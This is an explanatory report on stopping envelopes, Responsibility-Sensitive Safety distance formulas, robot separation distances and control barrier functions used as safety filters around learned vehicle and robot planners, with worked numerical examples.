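# Stopping Envelopes and Barrier Certificates as Safety Constraints for Robots and Vehicles

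## What do stopping envelopes and barrier certificates do?

Stopping envelopes and barrier certificates are mathematical limits on how a robot or vehicle may move. A stopping envelope is the space a machine must keep free so that it can always brake before hitting something. A barrier certificate is a function that assigns a number to every situation the machine can be in, and the sign of the number separates safe situations from unsafe ones. Engineers apply these limits to cars, drones, walking robots and factory arms, and increasingly to machines with a learned planner, which chooses motions using a trained model instead of hand-written rules.

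Consider a car that travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary object 34 metres ahead. Its learned planner outputs a command to accelerate. On the way to the motor the command passes through a separate component, which works out whether the car could still stop. The calculation assumes a response time (the time between a hazard becoming detectable and the brakes taking effect) of 0.3 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a braking rate of 4 m/s², example values that Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes for a car in traffic. If the car accelerates for those 0.3 seconds and only then brakes, it needs 35 metres to come to a halt, and it has 34. If it holds its speed for the same 0.3 seconds and then brakes, it needs a little under 33. So the component blocks the acceleration and applies the brakes. (The tyres could probably manage harder braking than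 4 m/s², but the component does not count on it.)

At that moment the car is still 34 metres from touching anything, so a check for present contact would allow the command. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, describes the same difficulty with steering. If the steering angle fails to match the bend for a fraction of a second, the car does not leave the road at once, but it can reach a point from which no later steering will keep it on. Because harm comes some time after the command that made it unavoidable, a useful limit has to act on the command.

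### From the sensors to the brakes

The figure of 34 metres is the result of several processing steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) produce images, echoes and clouds of points. Detection software finds what seem to be objects in this data and gives each one a box with a position and a size. Classification assigns each object a class, such as vehicle, cyclist, pedestrian or unknown, often with a confidence score. Tracking links each box to earlier boxes for the same object. The software uses the resulting tracking history, the object's stored past positions, to estimate its speed and direction.

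Prediction extends this motion a few seconds into the future. It commonly uses a different motion model for each class of object, since cars mostly follow lanes and a pedestrian can turn on the spot. The planner takes the objects, their predicted paths, a map and a route, and outputs either a command or a short path that a controller turns into commands. The safety filter, the component from the example, then lets the command through, changes it or replaces it. The brakes, motor and steering carry out the filter's output.

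Real systems combine or skip some of these steps. One neural network often does both detection and classification, and some learned planners go from images to a path without an explicit list of objects. A filter that measures distances to objects still needs such a list.

The safety filter usually uses the same object list as the planner. Intel publishes a C++ research library that implements Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe distances and proper responses in traffic proposed by Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. According to Intel's *Overview* of the library, it takes an object list and outputs limits on the car's forward and sideways acceleration. The carmaker has to write the software that turns sensor data into that list. Intel's *RSS System Architecture Overview* places the RSS check in parallel with the planner and gives the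 sensing subsystem a separate output port for each. Both ports carry data from the same subsystem, so an object that perception misses is absent from both, and a wrong object class can reach both the planner and the filter. The filter's independence from the planner's reasoning is valuable, but it still relies on the same perception data. A manufacturer could give the filter its own sensors. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), the paper that introduced RSS, instead proposes making the sensing system redundant, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect any one object.

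The two Intel pages describe the check differently. On the architecture page, it tests whether the planned action would break the envelope. In the *Overview*, it ignores the planner's output. It assumes that the car will accelerate as hard as it can during the response time, and restricts the command if the car could not stop after that. In the example, this filter would have intervened slightly earlier, when the gap fell to 35 metres, even if the planner had been holding a steady speed.

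### The basic terms

*The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), defines the *state* as the set of quantities sufficient to describe the machine and its surroundings and to predict what happens next. For the car in the example, the state is its own speed, the distance to the object and the object's speed. A *command* (also called a "control input" or "action") is what the machine can set anew in every control cycle, within hardware limits, such as brake pressure, motor torque or steering angle.

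A safety constraint is a condition on the state, and the *safe set* is the set of states that meet it. "The car is not touching the object" is too weak as a constraint, because many states that meet it already make a collision unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. They reserve the name "safe set" for states from which the machine can avoid failure for all future time.

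A better constraint is that the car can still stop before the object. A *stopping envelope* expresses this in metres, as the space that must stay free for the machine to stop before contact, given stated assumptions about reaction, braking and the motion of others. The RSS rule for following another car has this form. As Mobileye describes it, the car brakes as soon as the gap falls below a minimum distance, and keeps braking until the gap is large enough again or the car has stopped. Standards for industrial robots use a similar measure, the protective separation distance, which is the least distance they require between a moving robot and a person.

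*Forward invariance* is the property that a system which starts in a set stays in it. It makes a guarantee for the whole future possible, because if every step from inside the set ends inside it, checking the present step is enough, and there is no need to check an endless series of future moments. Some sets with this property are easy to find but of little use. A robot among fixed obstacles will never collide with them if it never moves, but, as Hsu and colleagues remark, customers may not accept such a robot. It is harder to find a set large enough for the robot to work in.

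A *barrier certificate* is a function of a system's state that proves the system cannot pass from its allowed starting states to the unsafe ones. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004), the function is zero or negative at every allowed starting state and positive at every unsafe one. Wherever the function is exactly zero, the system's motion never increases it, even under the worst disturbance within the stated bounds. A path from a starting state to an unsafe state would have to cross from zero to positive values, which the system's motion does not allow. The proof does not require calculating the system's infinitely many possible paths.

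That kind of proof concerns a system whose behaviour is settled in advance, apart from the disturbances. A car with a planner is different, since at each moment there is a choice of command. A *control barrier function* (CBF) is a barrier function for such a system, and it states which commands keep the system in the safe set. For the car, a natural candidate is the spare distance: the gap to the object minus the distance the car needs to stop. Far from the object the spare distance is large and almost any command will do. As it shrinks, the CBF permits less and less acceleration, and near zero only braking remains. So a stopping envelope and a CBF are not rivals. The envelope says how much room the machine needs, and the CBF turns the room left over into a limit on each command. (The signs can confuse a newcomer. In Prajna and Jadbabaie's certificates a positive value means danger, while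 a CBF in its now common form is positive where the machine is safe.)

A *safety filter* checks the planner's command and changes or replaces it when the command would violate a safety constraint. Wabersich and colleagues write that the command may come from a hand-designed controller, a learned one or a human driver, and that the filter should change it as little as safety permits. Hsu and colleagues observe that every safety filter depends in some way on a fallback, a manoeuvre that would keep the machine safe if it started now. For a car, the usual fallback is to brake.

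*Reclassification* is a change of an object's class while the system is tracking it, whether the new class is right or wrong. For example, a parked vehicle may be reclassified as a cyclist when the car gets close enough for a better view. A safety constraint is class-dependent if its parameters or the motion it assumes depend on the object's class, or if it exists only for some classes. Intel's library, for instance, separates vulnerable road users such as pedestrians from other traffic because a pedestrian's route may be unknown. Lidar measures distance and radar measures speed, but no sensor measures class directly. Trained software judges the class, and its judgement can change from one camera frame to the next while nothing on the road has changed. The theory has mostly not addressed this problem. Wabersich and colleagues assume that the filter has direct measurements of the state, and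 Hsu and colleagues make the same simplification through much of their review.

### Why a small limit around a large planner

An engineer can read a hand-written rule and ask when it fails, but a learned planner has a very large number of fitted values, and nobody can list in advance what it will do in every traffic situation. The obvious alternative is to test the planner by driving with it and counting the accidents.

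Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that counting accidents during test driving cannot establish that an automated car is safe enough. They put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one in a million hours and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times better. Showing a rate of one in a billion hours takes on the order of a billion hours of driving, or thirty billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Even then, a car that causes a fatal accident once in a billion hours on average has at least a 13 per cent chance of finishing the test without one, and its record would then look the same as that of a car that never causes any. The driving would also have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. They argue that simulation does not solve the problem, because a simulator that matches reality for one planner may not match it for the next. The new planner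 might do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way nobody has modelled.

The company making these arguments has its own method to promote, and the mileage requirement depends heavily on the factor of a thousand. Without that factor, the requirement drops to about thirty million miles, which a fleet can drive. The point about software changes is harder to answer, and it applies most strongly to learned planners, because their developers retrain them repeatedly. These arguments show only that test mileage is weak evidence about very rare events, not that a formal rule is correct.

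A person can check a small limit completely. Hasuo stresses that an RSS safety condition uses only present quantities, such as positions and speeds, and comes with a proper response, such as braking. The proof shows that if the condition holds now and the car carries out the response from now on, no collision follows, provided that other road users behave as assumed. The car can therefore check whether the response will keep it safe by comparing numbers it already has.

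That proof does not involve the planner, so the method suits a planner that nobody can analyse. Hasuo places RSS in an older design, the simplex architecture, in which a complicated controller drives while a simple decision module rates the situation acceptable, and a simple, predictable controller takes over otherwise. Safety then depends on the two simple parts. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the designer of the filter needs no knowledge of the task, and that the planner can learn by trial and error on the real machine because the filter stops trials that would damage it.

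Hasuo notes that each RSS rule covers one driving scenario, that there are very many scenarios, and that the planner operates on a best-effort basis where no rule applies. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal filter, which intervenes only when necessary, cannot be computed for most robots of practical interest. Working filters use a smaller safe set and therefore intervene more often than necessary.

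### Where the ideas come from

Working robots used the stopping rule by the 1990s. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996), in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, restricted their robot to velocities from which it could stop safely, and chose among these by progress towards the goal, forward speed and distance to the next obstacle. Their better-known article, *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (1997), reports that the robot, RHINO, drove safely among people at up to 95 centimetres a second. Barrier certificates come from control theory. Prajna and Jadbabaie published theirs in 2004 for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, and adapted the idea from earlier work on testing whether a model fits its data. Hsu and colleagues credit Wieland and colleagues with the first CBFs. In 2014 Ames, Grizzle and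 Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, gave CBFs a more permissive form, which lets a system approach the boundary of the safe set as long as it slows down on the way. They tested it on a car following another car, where the controller had to keep a safe distance even if that meant driving slower than the driver wanted. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method further in a 2017 journal article, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. RSS appeared in the same year, when Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to express the legal duty of care as mathematics. They proposed five rules, from keeping a distance to the car in front to avoiding any crash that one can avoid without causing another. Intel's architecture page lists two of the five as not yet implemented, including the rule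 about places with limited visibility.

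## How is a stopping envelope calculated?

A machine that has to stop covers ground in two stages. During the response time, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), the brakes are not yet acting, and a machine moving at speed v covers a distance of v·ρ. Then it brakes. If it loses speed at a steady rate a, it needs v/a seconds to come to a halt, and since its average speed on the way down is half of v, it covers v²/(2a). The stopping distance is the sum:

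v·ρ + v²/(2a)

A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second and a braking rate of 6 m/s², travels 10 metres before the brakes take effect and another 33.3 metres while braking, for a total of 43.3 metres. At 10 m/s it needs only 13.3 metres, because halving the speed halves the distance travelled before braking and quarters the braking distance. The engineer chooses the braking rate, ideally one that the car can reach even on a poor surface or downhill.

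The response time also depends on which steps are counted, and papers differ on this. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) counts from when sensor data comes in to when the software has computed a command. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) also includes the time until the brakes respond. It cites a figure of 0.4 seconds or less for classifying and tracking a newly detected road user, but allows one second for the whole response. A stopping envelope needs the longer definition because the car keeps its speed until the brakes take effect.

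### A car following another car

If the thing ahead is a moving car, 43.3 metres is too little in one respect and far too much in another. The follower may be speeding up at the moment the leader brakes, which lengthens its stop. But the leader cannot halt on the spot either. The RSS distance allows for both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a gap safe if it prevents a collision in the following worst case. The leader brakes at a rate a_max,brake. The follower accelerates at a_acc for the whole response time and only then brakes, at a_min,brake, until it stands still. With v_r for the speed of the rear car and v_f for that of the front car, the least safe gap is

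d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)²/(2·a_min,brake) − v_f²/(2·a_max,brake)

or zero, if the sum comes out negative.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, the follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² and will brake at 6 m/s², and the leader can brake at 8 m/s². In the response time the follower covers 10 metres at its old speed. Accelerating adds a mere 0.25 metres, but the car is now doing 21 m/s, and braking from that speed takes 36.75 metres instead of 33.3. That makes 47.0 metres for the follower. The leader travels 25 metres before it stops, and these count in the follower's favour, because that stretch of road is free by the time the follower needs it. The gap has to be 22.0 metres. If the object ahead stands still, the last term vanishes and the gap has to be 47.0 metres. (The 35 metres in the opening example of the report came from the same three terms.)

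The parameter a_min,brake is the least braking that the follower commits to, and the car can usually brake harder. De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki describe it in *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving* as a comfortable deceleration, chosen for the sake of the passengers and any driver following too closely behind.

The table changes one thing at a time and leaves the other values of the example alone.

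| Change to the example | Least safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0 m |
| Response time 1.0 s instead of 0.5 s | 36.3 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 18.3 m |
| Follower brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 6 | 40.4 m |
| Leader can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 27.0 m |
| Leader drives at 10 m/s instead of 20 | 40.8 m |
| Leader stands still | 47.0 m |
| Both cars drive at 30 m/s | 39.1 m |

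Raising both speeds by half adds only 17 metres, less than slowing the leader alone, because a faster leader also takes longer to stop. Near the values of the example, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 2.8 metres. The follower covers two of these at its current speed, and the rest comes from the extra speed it might pick up. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) mentions the rule that new drivers learn, to stay two to three seconds behind the car in front. The 22.0 metres in the example amount to 1.1 seconds. For a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the formula would give 51.3 metres, or 2.6 seconds, so the rule is about right for people.

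Dehler and colleagues use this sensitivity to decide when a car may hand some of its computing to a server at the roadside or in the cloud. The radio link lengthens the response time, so the car needs a larger envelope while the server plans its path. Suppose the on-board computer in the example responds in 0.5 seconds, the server responds in 1.0 seconds, and switching back takes 0.1 seconds. With more than 36.3 metres of room, the car may use the server. Between 36.3 and 24.8 metres (the distance for 0.6 seconds), Dehler and colleagues call the situation "guarded", and the car prepares its on-board planner. Below 24.8 metres, the car switches back to that planner and brakes.

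The value for the leader's hardest braking is a guess about an unknown car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a very high value makes the model hold in more cases but also makes the driving extremely defensive. At an infinite value, the follower has to treat every car ahead as if it stood still, and the required distance rises from 22.0 to 47.0 metres. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), Weast, an engineer at Intel, makes the same point with a race car: a follower that had to rule out every possible crash would always have to keep enough distance for a leader with the best brakes in the world. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, since these determine what any driver may assume about the others. No braking parameter covers a leader that runs into a lorry and stops within a few metres, instead of the 25 metres of braking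 distance that the follower counted on.

### The case the formula misses

The formula compares only the positions where the two cars come to rest, although they could also collide before then. Hasuo justifies this shortcut by considering three cases: the follower is faster than the leader throughout, slower throughout, or slower at first and faster later. In each case, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the follower has stopped, so it is enough to check those two moments. These cases cover every possibility only if the leader's hardest braking is stronger than the braking the follower commits itself to, an assumption Hasuo calls crucial.

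*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that a model of RSS is safe and optimal along the lane. The proof was done in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. The paper also derives Python code from the model, so that testers can run it in a simulator and trace any counterexample back to the mathematics. The theorem prover rules out errors in the reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the assumptions hold for a particular pair of cars.

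*Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* (Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues, 2022) examines the case where the follower can brake harder than the leader. In its example, the leader drives at 18 m/s and the follower at 15 m/s, and the follower may accelerate at 3 m/s². Braking rates of 4 m/s² for the leader and 6 m/s² for the follower reproduce the distances reported in the paper. With a response time of one second, the RSS formula gives a safe gap of 3.0 metres.

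When the leader brakes, it slows to 14 m/s in one second, while the follower speeds up to 18 m/s and the gap shrinks to 2.5 metres. The follower then brakes harder than the leader, but it starts 4 m/s faster and needs two more seconds to match the leader's speed. It would gain 4 metres in that time, which is more than the gap, so the cars collide about 1.8 seconds after the leader began to brake, with the follower still about 2.4 m/s faster. The formula allows this because it checks only where the cars end up. If they could pass through each other, the follower would stop first, the leader would roll clear, and they would end exactly bumper to bumper.

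The correction looks at the moment when the speeds are equal. With a_f and a_r for the braking rates of the front and rear car, the distance becomes

d = (v_r − v_f)·ρ + ½·(a_f + a_acc)·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ − v_f + a_f·ρ)²/(2·(a_r − a_f))

The first two terms are the distance the follower gains on the leader during the response time, and the last is the distance it gains from then until their speeds match. In the example this gives −3 + 3.5 + 4 = 4.5 metres, 50% more than RSS requires. The corrected formula applies when the follower has the stronger brakes, is the faster car at the end of the response time, and will stop no later than the leader. Otherwise the original formula applies. In the example, the original formula gives too short a distance for response times between about 0.45 and 1.3 seconds. According to Sidorenko and colleagues, earlier researchers had noticed the special case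 but left out the condition about which car stops first, so they required 38.2 metres at a response time of two seconds, where 32.2 are enough.

Strictly speaking, this is not an error in RSS, because the proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader. That assumption holds with the cautious values of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader, but it can fail when an engineer substitutes realistic ones, for instance for an automated car behind a heavy lorry. Engineers may be tempted to do so because a higher a_min,brake shortens the required gap, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves suggest a higher value for automated cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver.

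Sidorenko and colleagues also drop the assumption that the follower accelerates as hard as it can during the response time. Their method accepts any pattern of acceleration. If the real pattern is too complicated to calculate with, a simpler curve that never lies below it gives a distance that is safe, though longer than necessary. A cruise control with a known rule can therefore follow more closely than RSS permits. A learned planner has no such known rule, so unless some other component caps its acceleration, the only curve certain never to lie below its output is the car's full acceleration, which is the same assumption as in RSS.

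### What the car does when the gap is too small

For the length of the response time after the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response lets the follower do anything except accelerate harder than a_acc. After that, the follower must brake at a_min,brake or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A car standing still with an unsafe gap in front must not set off. The leader must never brake harder than a_max,brake.

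Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a follower that obeys this rule never hits the leader. No collision occurs while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes unsafe, the response either restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision, and the same argument then applies again.

With several cars around, the software computes the response to each of them separately and obeys the lowest limit on acceleration. This works because every limit along the lane is a maximum, so obeying the lowest satisfies them all. The scheme would fail if a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, because it could then be required to accelerate for one car and brake for another.

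For two cars heading towards each other, both stopping distances count in full. With the values of the example and equal braking, that is 47.0 metres twice, or 94.0 metres. (RSS expects the car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder, so in practice the two halves differ.)

A second distance applies across the lane. RSS measures it in coordinates that bend with the road, so that a car following the edge of a widening lane does not count as moving sideways. The worst case is that two neighbouring cars accelerate towards each other for the whole response time and then brake sideways until neither is drifting any more. A margin μ (mu) must remain between them even then. If u₁ and u₂ are the speeds at which the cars drift towards each other, and u₁,ρ and u₂,ρ the speeds they reach at the end of the response time, the least safe lateral distance is

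d_lat = μ + ½·(u₁ + u₁,ρ)·ρ + u₁,ρ²/(2·a_lat,brake) + ½·(u₂ + u₂,ρ)·ρ + u₂,ρ²/(2·a_lat,brake)

where the terms after μ again count as zero if their sum is negative. Take a response time of 0.5 s, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² and a margin of 10 centimetres, values picked only for illustration. Two cars that both keep straight then need about 16 centimetres between them. If one of them is drifting towards the other at half a metre per second, they need 63.

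A situation counts as dangerous only when the distance along the lane and the sideways distance are both too small. Cars can therefore drive side by side safely if they are far enough apart sideways. The proper response depends on which distance became too small last. The cars have to stop moving sideways if one closes in from the next lane, and the follower has to brake if the car ahead brakes. If the other driver ignores the rules, RSS also requires the car to take evasive action if it can do so without breaking a rule towards anybody else.

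De Iaco and colleagues propose counting swerving, as well as braking, as a normal response. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, whereas the time needed to move one lane over hardly depends on speed. Their model requires the car to steer into the next lane, while RSS treats it as a point that can slide sideways. They find that a car with a free lane beside it can safely follow more closely than RSS allows. Requiring a free lane is a major restriction, and they also assume that no car brakes and swerves at the same time or turns back once it has committed to a lane change.

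### Places the sensors cannot see into

All these distances refer to objects the car has detected, so they don't account for a child hidden behind a parked van. RSS requires the car to assume that a hidden spot may contain an object moving at any reasonable speed, and leaves the limits on what counts as reasonable to be set according to place and priority. If the car had to allow for any possible speed, it could never pull out past a building, because a fast enough vehicle might always be approaching behind it. The car may also assume that hidden road users have followed the rules.

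Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate the second assumption with a motorway example. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, even with no response time. If it had to allow for a stationary car hidden just in front of the car ahead, it would have to stay 45 metres back, much farther than drivers keep on busy motorways. RSS therefore lets it assume that the car ahead has also kept a safe distance. If the car ahead has not, and swerves at the last moment, the following car may hit the stationary one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that responsibility for such an accident is unclear.

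RSS similarly allows a car to assume that no pedestrian will dash out from behind a parked vehicle. Graubohm and colleagues find Mobileye's documents contradictory on this. In one passage, Mobileye dismisses as "too defensive" the low speeds that would follow from expecting people behind every parked car. In another, it clears the car of responsibility only if the car's average speed was lower than the pedestrian's between the moment the pedestrian came into view and the collision. To meet that condition, a car might have to pass parked vehicles at less than 10 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues also object that RSS is mainly a way to exclude responsibility, which is different from showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

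Their own approach solves the stopping distance for speed. If Δs is the distance to the point where someone could step out, the car may drive no faster than

v = √(ρ²·a² + 2·a·Δs) − ρ·a

With their values of a 1-second delay and 6.5 m/s² of braking, the car may travel at 10.9 m/s (39 km/h) when it is 20 metres from the spot, 3.9 m/s at 5 metres and 0.9 m/s at one metre. The limit applies only while a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s could still get in front of the car. It ends sooner if the car leaves more room to the side, and may never apply if the car leaves plenty.

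The calculation makes a car drive very slowly where there is little room. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit and three parked motorhomes, which the car had to pass at a distance of 32.5 centimetres. The calculated limit dropped to 0.46 m/s. The drive took 29.1 seconds, compared with 16.8 seconds for a car that ignored the hidden areas and 76 seconds with extremely pessimistic values. The example values are not cautious, since children can run twice as fast as the pedestrians in standard tests. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that developers should not decide alone how much of this risk a car may take, and they call for a public debate.

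### Robots among people

Fox, Burgard and Thrun's dynamic window approach contains the same inversion. At every step the software considers pairs of forward speed and turning speed. Each pair corresponds to a curved path, and the software measures the distance along that path to the nearest obstacle. It admits the pair only if

v ≤ √(2·dist·a)

and if the turning speed passes an equivalent test. This is the braking distance v²/(2a), solved for v. A robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² and has 90 centimetres of clear path may drive at up to 0.95 m/s. The "window" in the name is a further restriction, to speeds that the motors can reach before the next step.

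The test has no term for the response time, and it treats obstacles as standing still until the next sensor reading. Neither omission matters much at walking pace indoors, since a robot moving at 1 m/s travels only 10 centimetres in a tenth of a second. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 2 metres in that time, and the omissions could lead to a fatal collision.

Industrial robots need a more careful sum, because a fast arm may be working within reach of a person who is looking elsewhere. The formula for the protective separation distance became known through ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share their workspace with people:

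S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person walks from the moment the sensor could first detect them until the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds. Z_d covers errors in the person's measured position, and Z_r covers errors in the robot's.

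Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s. The robot moves towards them at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The robot moves 0.10 metres before braking and, if it slows down evenly, 0.15 metres while braking. Adding 0.2 metres for C and a total of 0.1 metres for the two Z terms gives a separation distance of 1.19 metres.

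The person's walking accounts for more than half of that distance. Halving the robot's speed without changing its reaction and stopping times shortens the distance by only 12.5 centimetres. If the slower robot also stops in half the time, the distance falls to 0.79 metres, mainly because the person has less time to get closer. At the original speed, a reaction time a tenth of a second longer would add 26 centimetres. Under RSS, both parties have duties and each may rely on the other to fulfil them, whereas this calculation gives the person no duties and assumes they keep walking towards the robot at full pace until it has stopped.

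The standards behind these numbers have changed recently. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, ISO 10218-2 now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, including the rules for robots that slow down or stop as a person approaches. The current edition of ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) came out in February 2025 and has a separate clause on minimum distances. Graubohm and colleagues (2023) took the walking speed of 1.6 m/s from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices, which has since had a new edition, dated 2024. The 0.2 metres above is only an example. Anyone laying out a real robot cell should take the walking speed and the value of C from the 2024 edition.

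### Stopping for anything

On factory floors, a safety laser scanner often enforces such a distance. It sweeps a laser beam across a plane, usually not far above the floor, and measures the distance to whatever reflects the beam. An engineer marks out a protective field in this plane, large enough for the machine to stop in. When anything big enough to register enters the field, the scanner switches off the signal that allows the machine to move. On a driverless transport vehicle, the field lies ahead of the vehicle, and many scanners switch to a longer field at higher speed. The scanner stops the machine for a person, a pallet or an empty cardboard box. It does not classify objects, so it cannot misclassify them, but it can miss a load that juts out above its plane.

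A car on a public road cannot work like this, because at 20 m/s it would need 47.0 metres clear of everything, and in traffic something is nearly always closer. It can keep a smaller clearance because its envelope depends on how its perception system classifies each object. Behind another car the gap falls to 22.0 metres, because the car in front would itself take 25 metres to brake. For pedestrians, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use other parameters and other assumptions about where they may go. Someone standing on a residential street could set off in any direction, so the car must be able to stay out of a circle of 50 centimetres around them. The car needs no circle around someone waiting on the pavement at a red pedestrian light, because it may assume that they will stay there, and it needs none around a litter bin in either place.

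## How does a barrier certificate limit each command?

In its original form, a barrier certificate applies to a machine whose commands are already settled, such as a car braking towards a fixed obstacle. The state x of this car consists of the gap d and the speed v, and an equation dx/dt = f(x, w) gives the rate at which the state changes. The disturbance w stands for anything the engineer knows only within bounds, for instance how well the tyres grip on a given road. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, requires a function B with three properties:

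- B(x) ≤ 0 at every state in which the machine may start
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- (∂B/∂x)·f(x, w) ≤ 0 at every state and for every disturbance within the bounds

The term ∂B/∂x contains the slopes of B, one for each state variable. Multiplying these slopes by f gives dB/dt, the rate at which B changes as the machine moves. The machine cannot go from a starting state to an unsafe one because B would have to rise along the way, which the third property rules out.

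For the braking car, B = v²/(2a) − d has all three properties if a is the weakest braking expected on that road. The car may start wherever its stopping distance fits into the gap d, which makes B zero or negative. The unsafe states have d below zero, which makes B positive. If the brakes actually deliver a rate b, then dB/dt = v·(1 − b/a). This is never positive as long as b is at least a, so the exact value of b isn't needed.

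The third property is stronger than the proof needs, which is only that B cannot rise through zero. Prajna also gives a weaker version, in which B has to fall only where it equals zero, but must fall strictly there. A zero rate of change would not be enough. For example, if a point moves to the right at constant speed and B = x³, the slope of B is zero at x = 0, so dB/dt is zero too, yet B passes from negative to positive. The third property has a practical advantage over the weaker version because any weighted average of two valid certificates is also valid, so software can search for one by convex optimisation, a well-understood numerical method. If the equations are polynomials, the software looks for expressions that are sums of squares and therefore cannot be negative. Prajna mentions an application to a NASA life-support system with six modes of operation and ten continuous variables.

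A machine with several modes gets one function for each. An additional condition covers the moment of switching: if the old mode's function is zero or negative just before the switch, the new mode's function must be zero or negative just after it. Suppose the car is doing 10 m/s at a gap of 15 metres and drives from dry road, where it can brake at 5 m/s², onto wet road, where it can brake at 3. Its stopping distance jumps from 10 metres to 16.7, and B jumps from −5 to +1.7. The condition fails at the switch, although the car has hardly moved. (An engineer can model a change in an object's class as a switch of this kind.)

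### From a proof to a condition on commands

With a planner in charge, the command u enters the equation of motion:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u

Here f(x) describes how the state evolves when the command is zero, and g(x) is the effect of each unit of command. From now on, h denotes the function with its sign reversed, so the safe set is all states where h ≥ 0.

In the 1940s Nagumo proved that such a set is forward invariant exactly when h does not fall at any point of the boundary, where h = 0. (The slopes of h must not all be zero there, for the same reason as with x³.) A filter could apply this result by passing every command until the state reaches the boundary and then switching to a fallback. Wabersich and colleagues simulate such a filter on an upside-down pendulum while the desired command applies full torque one way and then the other. The pendulum stays within its limits, but near the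 boundary the torque jumps rapidly back and forth, which is undesirable in a real motor.

The first CBFs, by contrast, in effect required that h never fall anywhere in the safe set, according to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019). If h is a car's spare distance, the car could never use any of it. Even with a kilometre to spare, it would have to brake at once and as hard as it can.

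The now common form lies between the two. A function h is a CBF if at every state in the region considered there is at least one command u, within the machine's limits, that satisfies

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

L_f h is (∂h/∂x)·f(x), the rate at which h changes when the command is zero. L_g h is (∂h/∂x)·g(x), the change in that rate for each unit of command. The left-hand side is therefore dh/dt. On the right, α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The usual choice is α(h) = γ·h, where the engineer sets the constant γ. The constraint therefore lets h fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero.

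For α(h) = γ·h, the invariance proof is short. If h falls at exactly the permitted rate, it follows the curve h(0)·e^(−γt), which approaches zero without reaching it. If h never falls faster than permitted, it stays on or above this curve, so a machine that starts in the safe set stays in it. The comparison lemma, a standard result about differential equations, extends the argument to other choices of α. Ames and colleagues stress that the condition also drives the machine back towards the safe set if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. Outside the set, h is negative, so the right-hand side of the condition is positive and h has to rise, provided that the machine has commands that satisfy the condition.

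The condition is also no stricter than necessary. Ames and colleagues state a converse for closed, bounded sets whose boundary meets Nagumo's requirement on the slopes. If some controller can keep the machine in such a set, then h is a CBF on it.

### The filter

Usually many commands satisfy the condition. The filter chooses the one closest to the planner's command u_plan:

minimise ‖u − u_plan‖², subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

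Once the state is known, L_f h, L_g h and α(h) have fixed values, so the condition is linear in u. Because the quantity to minimise is quadratic, the task is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in every control cycle. Each additional safety constraint adds another linear condition. If there is only one condition and the command has no limits of its own, a formula gives the answer directly.

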